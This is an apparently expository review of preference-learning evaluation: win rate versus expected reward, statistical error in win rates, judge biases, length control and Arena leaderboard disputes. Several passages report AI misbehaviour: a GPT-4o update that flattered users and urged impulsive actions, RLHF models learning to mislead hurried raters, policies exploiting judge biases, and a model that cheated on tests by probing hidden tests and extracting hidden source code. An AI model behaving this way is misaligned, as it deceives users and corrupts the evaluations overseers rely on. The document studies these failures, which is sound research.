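### Is there a true reward to lose?

Distortion matters only if users' utilities are real quantities. Comparisons may reveal only the order of the responses, which is why Sriraman and Block prefer win rate to expected reward. On this view, a result about expected reward can depend on a scale the researcher made up.

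Huang, Block and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling is suboptimal for expected reward and recommended adding a χ² penalty. Sriraman and Block object to the earlier paper's use of squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-N selects.

The pairwise win-rate error, ε, replaces squared error. Each pair of responses drawn from the reference model gets two scores, one from the reward model and one from the true reward. Each score is 1, ½ or 0 depending on whether the first response wins, ties or loses. ε is the average absolute difference between the two scores. Without ties, it is one minus the reward model's pairwise accuracy on the reference model's responses.

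Let π* be any policy that best-of-N is trying to match. Up to a constant factor, the win rate that best-of-N gives up against π* is at most

N · ε · log(1/ε) + Σ_y max(π*(y) − M · π₀(y), 0), where M = N/log(1/ε).

The first term limits the damage from reward hacking. Choosing among N samples can make a response at most N times as likely as before, so errors can become at most about N times as common. The second term measures how much of π* is out of reach. If π* gives a response half the time and the reference model gives it 1% of the time, that response contributes 0.4 when M = 10 and nothing when M = 50. Raising N increases the first term and reduces the second, so N needs tuning. Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method that only samples from the reference model and scores the samples can have a better worst-case guarantee.

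Best-of-N still gets worse if N is too large. One proposed fix is to draw many samples and return a random one from the top 1/M by score. For a fixed M, drawing more samples then can't make the guarantee worse. With M = 10, this policy wins about 95% of comparisons with the reference model when the same reward model scores the responses.

Best-of-N is optimal for win rate but not for expected reward, because win rate limits how much a rare response can matter. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a true reward of 100, all the others have rewards between 0 and 1, and the reward model wrongly ranks the exceptional response last. The reward model's pairwise error is only 0.2%. Best-of-16 almost never returns the exceptional response, so its mean reward is below 1, compared with 100 for a policy that always returns it. But best-of-16 beats the reference model about 94% of the time, only 6 percentage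 points less than that policy. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bounds for expected reward relied on rare, high-reward responses, which have little effect on win rate.

Win rate ignores the strength of preferences, which is an advantage in one analysis and the source of distortion in the other. When rewards are only right or wrong, the conflict disappears because win rate against a fixed opponent increases linearly with expected reward. Huang and colleagues had already found that tuned best-of-N is optimal in that case. For other rewards, the choice of metric depends on whether the size of the difference between rewards is meaningful.

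Strength of preference can be given meaning without asking people to report a number. A user who would give up a guaranteed ordinary answer for a 2% chance of an exceptional one must value the exceptional answer far more. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to justify averaging such utilities. Suppose that individuals and society both rank gambles according to the axioms of expected utility, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society must then rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't show how to put two people's utilities on the same scale, and this seems to be the strongest reason to doubt average utility.

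Sriraman and Block's model can't resolve disagreements between users because it assumes one true ranking of responses and a judge who applies it without error. It therefore can't represent the population that split over A and B. Their argument shows that comparisons alone may not justify a numerical target, but it leaves open whether users lose something when a developer ignores how strongly they prefer one response to another.

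### Data that would reveal intensity

Asking each user to judge the same pair twice provides information that a single vote doesn't. In the original population, where A wins 53% of the votes, a user's two votes would agree 87% of the time if their errors were independent. If every user instead valued A 0.011 above B, the two votes would agree only 50% of the time.

Two votes per user still don't show which response is better. Suppose 40% of users prefer A by 1, 35% prefer B by 1 and 25% are indifferent. A again wins about 53% of the votes and repeated votes again agree about 87% of the time, but now A has the higher average utility. Many repeated votes would distinguish this population from the previous one, provided people judged afresh each time instead of remembering their previous answer. Even then, large differences in utility are hard to measure. With s = 10, a user who prefers A by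 0.6 chooses it 99.8% of the time and a user who prefers it by 1 chooses it almost every time, so their votes are hard to tell apart.

Asking different questions may be more informative than repeating the same ones. Halpern and colleagues describe results for models in which users' utilities depend on known features of the responses. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of users in the population, while one is not. Asking for the best of three responses can also work, and the time a person takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. However, the training method has to take into account which votes came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bounds on distortion for RLHF and Nash learning, which pool all the votes, stay the same however many comparisons each user provides.

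Inferring intensity from ordinary data requires stronger assumptions. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) worry that frequent weak preferences can outweigh rare strong ones during training. Their version of DPO treats the strength of each preference as a random draw and learns the distribution of strengths from binary labels. They report better results than DPO on three datasets, but their metrics, win rate and the policy's likelihoods on labelled pairs, don't show whether the people with strong preferences got more of what they wanted.

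Developers could also ask users directly how strongly they prefer one answer. If users could choose "slightly better" or "much better", one vote from each would reveal the split over A and B. B would lead as long as "much" counted for more than 1.5 times "slightly", since 40% × 1.5 equals 60%. Developers would have to choose that weight using their own judgement, because it can't be derived from the data, and users may interpret the words differently. Users would also have a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give users no reason to misreport their preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the wishes of one randomly chosen user. For the original population, this rule would answer A 60% of the time and give an average utility of 0.47, compared with 0.64 for always answering B.

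Knowing who the user is can help more than knowing how strong their preferences are. A service that gave A to the users who prefer it and B to the rest would reach an average utility of 0.76. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) adapts Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as age groups and professions, using one comparison per user. The method has the same worst-case distortion bound of about s/2 within every group, and its distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows.

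They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating each person's ratings as utilities and simulating one vote per person. The votes always followed the ratings, so s was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. In the worst-served of six groups, average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. An untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often did better than ordinary Nash learning, at 1.12, because ordinary Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it in several groups. These losses are much smaller than the worst cases in the theory, but choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among a language model's responses. Brodkey and colleagues also didn't include RLHF in the comparison.

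## How reliable is a measured win rate?

A model's theoretical win rate covers all prompts, responses and raters, but evaluators estimate it from a few hundred comparisons, often judged by a single language model. The estimate can be off by several percentage points even when the evaluator is careful, and by more when a developer chooses which results to publish.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

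If n comparisons are independent and the true win rate is W, the standard error of the measured win rate is √(W(1 − W)/n). AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so near 50% the standard error is √(0.25/805), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.5 points. The best Llama model that Tsai and colleagues trained won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. Its win rate of 48.3% is not statistically distinguishable from 50%.

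Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts, so detecting small differences takes far more prompts than most benchmarks have. The numbers below give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| One model against its anchor (51% rather than 50%) | 19,600 |
| Two models against the same anchor, on different prompts | 39,200 for each model |
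| Two models against the same anchor, on the same prompts, with different verdicts on 25% of them | 19,600 |
| The same, with different verdicts on 10% of them | 7,800 |

Detecting a five-point difference takes a twenty-fifth as many prompts as detecting a one-point difference, so AlpacaEval is just large enough to distinguish a 55% win rate against the anchor from 50%.

Using the same prompts for both models helps because a prompt on which both win, or both lose, adds nothing to the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends computing the difference on each question and reporting a standard error for those differences. This requires no further evaluation if the evaluator keeps the individual verdicts. Tsai and colleagues used the same prompts for both models but treated the evaluations as independent. Even so, their trained 8B model's raw win rate against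 GPT-4o was 8.3 points, or 3.4 standard errors, above that of Llama 3.1 70B.

The simple formula gives too small a standard error when prompts are related. Suppose the 805 prompts are 161 questions, each worded five ways, and the verdicts on two wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.1 points. The same problem arises when the evaluator samples several answers to each prompt and counts each answer as a new prompt. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one from the simple formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

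Comparing many models produces more false alarms. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten "significant" differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual paired test as built for two models, and develops a single statistical model for comparing many models at once.

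Models are often ranked without accounting for any of this. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores answers for accuracy instead of collecting votes. In 391 of the pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant. Neighbouring models on such a long list are bound to have similar scores, but readers still tend to treat rank 12 as better than rank 13.

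### Repeating the training

Testing a trained model on more prompts measures its win rate more precisely, but doesn't show whether the same method would produce an equally good model next time. He and colleagues found that win rates varied between seeds by 3.0 points for PPO and 0.5 for DPO. With that variation and three runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √((3.0² + 0.5²)/3) ≈ 1.8 points, no matter how many prompts are used.

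Tsai and colleagues trained three of their models with the same basic recipe, one run each, and the raw win rates against GPT-4o were 48.3%, 41.8% and 42.9%. The runs used different scripts and training budgets, so the spread doesn't reflect chance alone, but it is larger than many of the improvements that papers report for new methods. Switching between two learning rates also changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points, so a comparison of methods can depend on how carefully researchers tuned each one.

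### Random and systematic judge errors

Suppose a judge names the wrong winner a quarter of the time, regardless of which model wrote which response. A model with a true win rate of 60% keeps three quarters of its wins and gains a quarter of its losses, so it scores 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. For an error rate of e,

measured win rate = ½ + (1 − 2e)(W − ½).

With e = 0.25, every gap halves, so the evaluator needs about four times as many prompts to detect it. The models stay in the same order.

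A judge that makes fewer mistakes can distort the win rate more if its mistakes favour one side. If a model should win 60% of comparisons and the judge wrongly gives 30% of those wins to the opponent, with no other mistakes, the judge is wrong on only 18% of comparisons. But the model's measured win rate drops from 60% to 42%, so it appears to be the worse model.

Even errors that favor neither model can reverse a ranking if the judge is less accurate on some kinds of prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for essays and half are mathematics problems. Model A beats the anchor on 70% of essays and 50% of problems, and model B on 50% of essays and 72% of problems, so the true win rates are 60% for A and 61% for B. If the judge errs on 10% of essays and 30% of problems, the measured win rates are 58% for A and 54% for B.

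A judge can also be too consistent. If 60% of raters prefer a model's answer on every prompt, the model's win rate is 60%, but a judge that always picks the majority's favourite would give it 100%. AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability instead of picking a winner. That solves the problem only if the probability matches how raters would split.

Some biases are easy to neutralise. Suppose a judge picks the first response regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons and the better response in the rest. A model with a true win rate of 60% scores 68% if its response always comes first and 48% if it always comes second. If the evaluator randomises the order, the model scores 58%, because the bias then acts like random error.

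People have position biases too. Arena started inserting comparisons into ordinary chats in March 2026 and counting those votes in May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left. They also favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry fit to keep these biases from affecting the ratings.

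### Length-controlled win rate

Length is harder to deal with because longer answers are sometimes better. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily length could distort the benchmark when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. They asked the anchor model, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, to answer the prompts again in different styles. It won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

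Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For each prompt, the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer to the anchor's are the sum of three terms:

- a constant for the difference in quality between the two models;
- φ · tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation across prompts;
- a term for how difficult the instruction is for the anchor, scaled separately for each model.

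The tanh function flattens out, so doubling an already long answer makes little difference. To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero for every prompt and averages the predicted probabilities. For example, suppose the two models are equally good, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the anchor's. The log-odds are 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, which gives a raw win rate of 65%. The length-controlled win rate is 50%.

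With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the requests for brevity and detail. Claude 2.1's still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%. Some of that variation may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the benchmark's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

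The correction assumes that length has the same kind of effect on every prompt. It also assumes that the regression can predict what would happen at equal lengths, which is doubtful if a model's answers are nearly always longer than the anchor's. Tsai and colleagues' third-round Mistral model averaged 7,506 characters per answer, more than five times its starting length, and they didn't check whether the correction worked for answers that long.

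Length control assumes that any preference for length is a mistake. Under Zhang and Ranganath's first condition, two pairs of responses with the same preference probability must get the same score, and length control violates this condition whenever the pairs differ in length. That is reasonable if the judge favors long answers and human raters don't, because the adjusted number is then closer to the raters' win rate. If raters also like longer answers, the correction removes part of what they prefer. Dubois and colleagues note that humans had similar biases in the data used to design AlpacaEval, but they doubt that developers could have exploited those biases as much as the judge's.

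The length-controlled win rate also looks more precise than it is. In Tsai and colleagues' results, AlpacaEval gave a standard error of at most 0.26 points for length-controlled win rates, compared with up to 1.9 for raw ones. The smaller error describes how well the regression fits, not how much the win rate would change with different prompts.

Other aspects of style besides length also affect votes, and the effects of style may differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena dropped its style adjustment from the search leaderboard because style seemed to influence votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

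### Judges that favour their relatives

Dubois and colleagues also had three models judge the same answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the anchor:

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

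All three judges put the models in the same order, and none ranked itself above GPT-4 Turbo. But Claude's lead over Mistral ranged from 2 points, when Mistral was the judge, to 15. The models also differed greatly in strength, so the stable order is only weak evidence that judges would agree on how to rank two similar models.

These results describe judges from 2024, and the size of a bias in GPT-4 Turbo is weak evidence of its size in a judge released in 2026. Later work still finds bias, however. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which found that judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. Li and colleagues' measure of this favouritism averaged about 24% when the judge had generated the data, and 3% to 9% when the judge and the model that generated the data only belonged to the same family. In Tsai and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o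 both scored the training responses and judged the results, so some of the measured improvement may reflect resemblance to GPT-4o.

One study found that a model giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. The researchers designed the answer to exploit the judge, so an ordinary model would be unlikely to produce it by chance. But training a policy against a judge rewards it for exploiting this kind of weakness, and longer training makes it more likely to find one. Using a different judge for the final evaluation reduces the chance that the policy has learned to exploit the judge that scores it.

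Human labels can correct a judge's bias, but the corrected win rate may be no more precise than one based on the human labels alone. Suppose a judge gives a model a win rate of 58% on 10,000 prompts. On a random 500 of them, the judge gives it 59% and people give it 52%, so the evaluator subtracts 7 points and reports 51%. If the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the 500, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the human labels alone. If they disagree on only a tenth, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. Disagreement that low is rare on open-ended prompts, where even two people often disagree.

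### Who votes on Arena, and on what

A public leaderboard with human voters avoids many of these problems, but its ratings depend on who visits and what they ask. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, which have longer and harder prompts and involve more coding. Adding these votes changes the mix of prompts, so a model's rating can change even if the model and people's preferences stay the same. A developer whose users ask specialised questions may care more about the prompts Arena classes as expert-level, which made up only 5.5% of the total when Arena introduced the category in November 2025.

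Arena also discards votes. Since July 2025, it has limited the votes it counts on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes and deliberately departs from weighting prompts by how often they occur. It also filters out conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering (less than 4% of votes) and, since September 2025, votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Each choice is easy to defend, but together they mean that the rating is based on prompts and voters that Arena has partly selected.

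### Private testing and selective reporting

The sharpest dispute about Chatbot Arena is over which results become public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic labs tested none. Developers could see each variant's score, choose which model to release, and keep the other scores private.

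The highest of many ratings is likely to be too high, because every rating is partly luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest rating among 50 equally good variants would then be about 14 points too high on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 preprint, claims much larger effects based on a simulation. It gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's figure seems about right for the contribution of luck alone. The bias also fades as new votes arrive after release. If the old votes stay in the calculation, it roughly halves once there are as many new votes as old ones.

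Researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is true, since each extended about 20 points either way. The difference was ordinary noise, but it was enough to move a model several places. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

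That second gap may partly reflect real differences. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the best model on Arena is the one its voters like most, and a developer can tune a variant to their preferences. In a statement that Simon Willison (2025) republished, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference. Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

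Access to data may help with this kind of tuning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. One of its experiments used ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% raised its win rate on that test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language-model judge, so the result doesn't show how much human voters' ratings would rise. That objection is fair, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style prompts without improving much elsewhere.

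Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena works closely with the developers it ranks. Arena denied that it favoured large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Willison complained that Arena's first response skipped the most important point, that developers could pick the best of dozens of scores and keep the rest secret.

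Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published that May, a score was "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and the label stayed until the model had 2,000 new votes. Under the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every model first tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score until it has enough new votes, but the policy doesn't specify a number. Developers may still test several variants, and Arena still shares those results only with them, so the critics' main demand, that every private score become public, remains unmet. The usual minimum for a stable rating has also fallen from 3,000 votes to 1,000. With 1,000 votes, a 95% confidence interval extends about 21 points either way.

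Readers can allow for hidden tests even without knowing how many there were. Yang and Chen calculate how many variants could have been tested privately before a published lead stopped being convincing. The number is higher when the variants are nearly identical, because they make similar mistakes and so give fewer chances of a lucky score. In their illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants give as many chances as 5 to 19 independent ones, so a lead would have to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors to be convincing, compared with 1.6 for a single test.

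### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset from the GPT-4 era, removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. In both, the second-ranked version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have an outsized effect on a Bradley–Terry fit, because a vote's effect on a rating is proportional to the difference between the actual and predicted results.

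| Dataset | Judge | Votes removed to change the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 |

This finding is a good reason to treat the top two models as tied, but not to distrust every rating. The search deliberately picks the most influential votes, and two models that are practically tied will swap places after a tiny change, however many votes there are. Arena's rankings based on confidence intervals are supposed to show such ties, but removing a small share of votes could change some of those rankings too, because any rule with a cut-off has borderline cases.

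Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged its 80 carefully written questions. But it also has only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would also make it more robust. They also cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved models by up to five ranks. Random votes should shrink the gaps between models without reordering them, so these shifts may mostly reflect how close the models' scores were.

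### What to report with a win rate

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts, the anchor, the judge, the treatment of ties, the decoding settings and the uncertainty. Papers often don't report the treatment of ties or the decoding settings, although either can change the result more than a new training method does.

Suppose a model wins 300 comparisons, loses 200 and ties 305. Its win rate is 56% if a tie counts as half a win, 60% if the evaluator drops ties and 37% if only outright wins count. Arena usually counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. For comparisons in ordinary chats, however, it leaves out skipped votes, so every vote it counts has a winner.

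Decoding settings control how a model turns its probabilities into text. A higher temperature makes word choice more random, and a token limit cuts off long answers. Three papers used AlpacaEval with different settings. *RainbowPO* (2024) used a temperature of 0.7, restricted sampling to the most probable words and allowed 4,096 tokens. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used the same temperature but allowed only 1,024 tokens. Tsai and colleagues used a temperature of 0.001 and allowed 4,096 tokens, and about 5% of their final Llama model's answers still reached or nearly reached the limit. A model with long answers could easily do worse under the 1,024-token limit for reasons unrelated to its training.

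A full report of that Llama model's win rate would take only a few sentences. After one training run with three rounds of DNO, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered AlpacaEval's 805 prompts at a temperature of 0.001 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. At most 13 of those prompts also appeared word for word in its training data. GPT-4o, which had also scored the training responses, compared each answer with one of its own, generated at a temperature of 0. The trained model won 388 comparisons, lost 416 and tied one, which gives a win rate of 48.3% if the tie counts as half a win. The standard error from the choice of prompts is 1.8 points, and the error from the choice of training run is unknown.

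## Should one metric guide preference-learning research?

Even an accurately measured win rate can be the wrong metric for a decision. Developers use metrics to train models, compare research methods and decide whether to release a model. Training requires a signal that a computer can produce millions of times and that stays reliable as the policy changes. Comparing methods requires a score that different teams compute in the same way. A release decision requires evidence about serious failures, including those most users would never encounter.

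An argument about one of these uses may not apply to the others. A judge with a few biases may be good enough for comparing two methods, but a policy trained against that judge can learn to exploit those biases. The case for win rate as the common metric is strongest for comparing methods and weakest for deciding whether to release a model.

### The case for a common target

Zhang and Ranganath say that preference learning has so many algorithms and evaluations that researchers and practitioners struggle to decide where to put their effort. They argue that classification has less of this problem because it has a shared principle, maximum likelihood, under which the best model is the one that gives the observed labels the highest probability. If a classifier gives the correct labels of three pictures probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Anyone who proposes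 a new loss for classifiers can work out how it relates to likelihood. Zhang and Ranganath want win rate to play the same role in preference learning.

Their advice to researchers follows from this. Those who work on objectives like DPO's should bring them closer to win rate, for example by sampling fresh responses throughout training. They could also borrow from the theory of surrogate losses, which studies when minimising a convenient loss also minimises the one that matters. Researchers who already optimise a win rate should get better at optimising it, and here statistics may help. For one prompt, let V(y) be the h-win rate of always giving response y, let V(π) be its average under the policy, and let π* be the policy with probabilities proportional to π₀(y) · exp(V(y)/β). For any policy π,

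V(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(V(y)/β) over all responses. Z doesn't depend on π, so maximising the penalised win rate means bringing π as close as possible to π*. Statisticians call this kind of problem variational inference, and they have developed ways to reduce the noise in its gradient estimates.

The common target also helps explain the habit of chaining several methods together. RLHF's objective follows win rate most closely, followed by DPO and then supervised fine-tuning, but the order reverses when the methods are ranked by how easy they are to optimise. Zhang and Ranganath see this as a reason to combine them.

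Researchers train classifiers by likelihood but still judge them by accuracy, calibration and how serious particular mistakes are. The analogy with classification therefore gives less support than it seems to for using a single metric in preference learning. Win rate could be a common reference point for analysing training objectives, as likelihood is, without being the only metric researchers use.

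Shared benchmarks have a good record elsewhere in machine learning. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, entrants had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. A neural network failed on about 15% of the photographs, and the next-best entry failed on about 26%. Every entrant used the same images and the same metric, so other researchers could see how large the gap was, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

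A metric fixed in advance also limits selective reporting. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and researchers test for an improvement on five independent metrics at the 5% level. They have a 23% chance of getting at least one false positive, which they could then highlight.

### When raters like the worse answer

The best-known failure of user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released in late April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

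OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

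The A/B test is the troubling part because it was about as close as a developer can get to measuring the win rate that matters commercially. Its participants were real users with their own prompts, and the measures OpenAI takes from such tests include preferences in side-by-side comparisons. More votes would have shown more precisely how much people liked the update, but not what was wrong with it. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

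However, the episode isn't a clean test of win rate, because the new reward signal came from ratings of single answers, not comparisons, and OpenAI combined it with many other signals. A developer training on win rate alone might have done better or worse.

Raters can also choose false answers because checking them takes time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems. The models were small by today's standards, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. But better models can write more persuasive mistakes, and raters with only a few minutes may still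 accept them.

### Pressure on a proxy

Raters' mistakes do more damage when training seeks them out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised policies for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain from best-of-N sampling followed

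gain = d · (a − b · d),

where a sets how fast the reward rises at first and b how soon the proxy's errors overtake it. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The true gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. At a divergence of 9, or about 22,000 samples, the true gain has dropped to 0.75. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only the proxy misses the peak. Win rates from a separate judge could reveal the decline. Over-optimisation is therefore a strong reason to keep the training signal separate from the evaluation, but it isn't a reason to reject win rate as a metric.

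A research community can optimize for a metric even if nobody trains on it, because picking the best of 100 published methods by a single benchmark is a kind of best-of-100 selection. Suppose the methods' true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the benchmark judge's biases add an independent error with the same standard deviation. The top-scoring method would typically lead the average by about 7 points, but only half of that lead would be real. Retesting the few best methods with different judges and prompts would reveal much of the error, and would take far less work than retesting all 100.

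Replacing raters with programs doesn't remove the problem. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on its tasks. METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so a model's cheating rate depends partly on the test.

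### Are preferences the right target?

None of this settles whether developers should aim at preferences at all, and Lambert doubts that they should. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies a single reward only for preferences that satisfy their axioms, and he argues that the preferences in RLHF satisfy almost none of them. They change during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They also reduce honesty, tone, length and much else to one number. OpenAI conceded something similar in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, where it said that no single default personality can suit every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

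Lambert traces the idea of scoring choices to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, but others have questioned it. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same as a preference, and Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may vote for a flattering answer while wishing they were less susceptible to flattery, but the dataset will record only the vote.

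Some of these objections are more serious for reward models than for win rate. Suppose a rater is torn between a blunt answer and a tactful one and picks each half the time. Correcting the spelling in the blunt answer produces a version that beats the original 95% of the time, yet the rater is still torn between that version and the tactful answer. A Bradley–Terry model can't fit this, because it would require the corrected version to beat the tactful answer 95% of the time too. Win rate avoids this problem because it only averages votes, but it is 50% both when a rater is torn between two answers and when the rater doesn't care. Drift and framing affect win rate as much as reward models.

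*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for a more radical position, that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. For example, a student may prefer a tutor who hands over the answers, but a reasonable standard would judge the tutor by whether the student learns. On this view, a vote is at best evidence about whether a response meets the standard.

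Somebody has to write and apply such standards, and people will disagree about both, but developers already do some of this. Lambert cites the pages of instructions for ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness that OpenAI gave its raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Votes from raters who follow such instructions measure a standard as well as a preference. Outsiders mostly can't check how faithfully the finished model reflects that standard, because companies rarely release the data that links the instructions to the model.

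### Better judges and separate limits

Zhang and Ranganath have a partial answer to these criticisms, because their theorem assumes that evaluation uses preference data alone and that the judges are already chosen. Different judges produce different win rates, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

Suppose two models answer 80% of prompts equally well. On the rest, one gives a confident falsehood and the other a correct but hesitant answer. If hurried raters choose the falsehood 70% of the time, the less truthful model has a win rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%. If raters with sources and plenty of time choose it only 10% of the time, its win rate is 42%. A developer worried about sycophancy could also ask users a week later which advice they were glad to have received. All three measures are win rates that satisfy the theorem's conditions.

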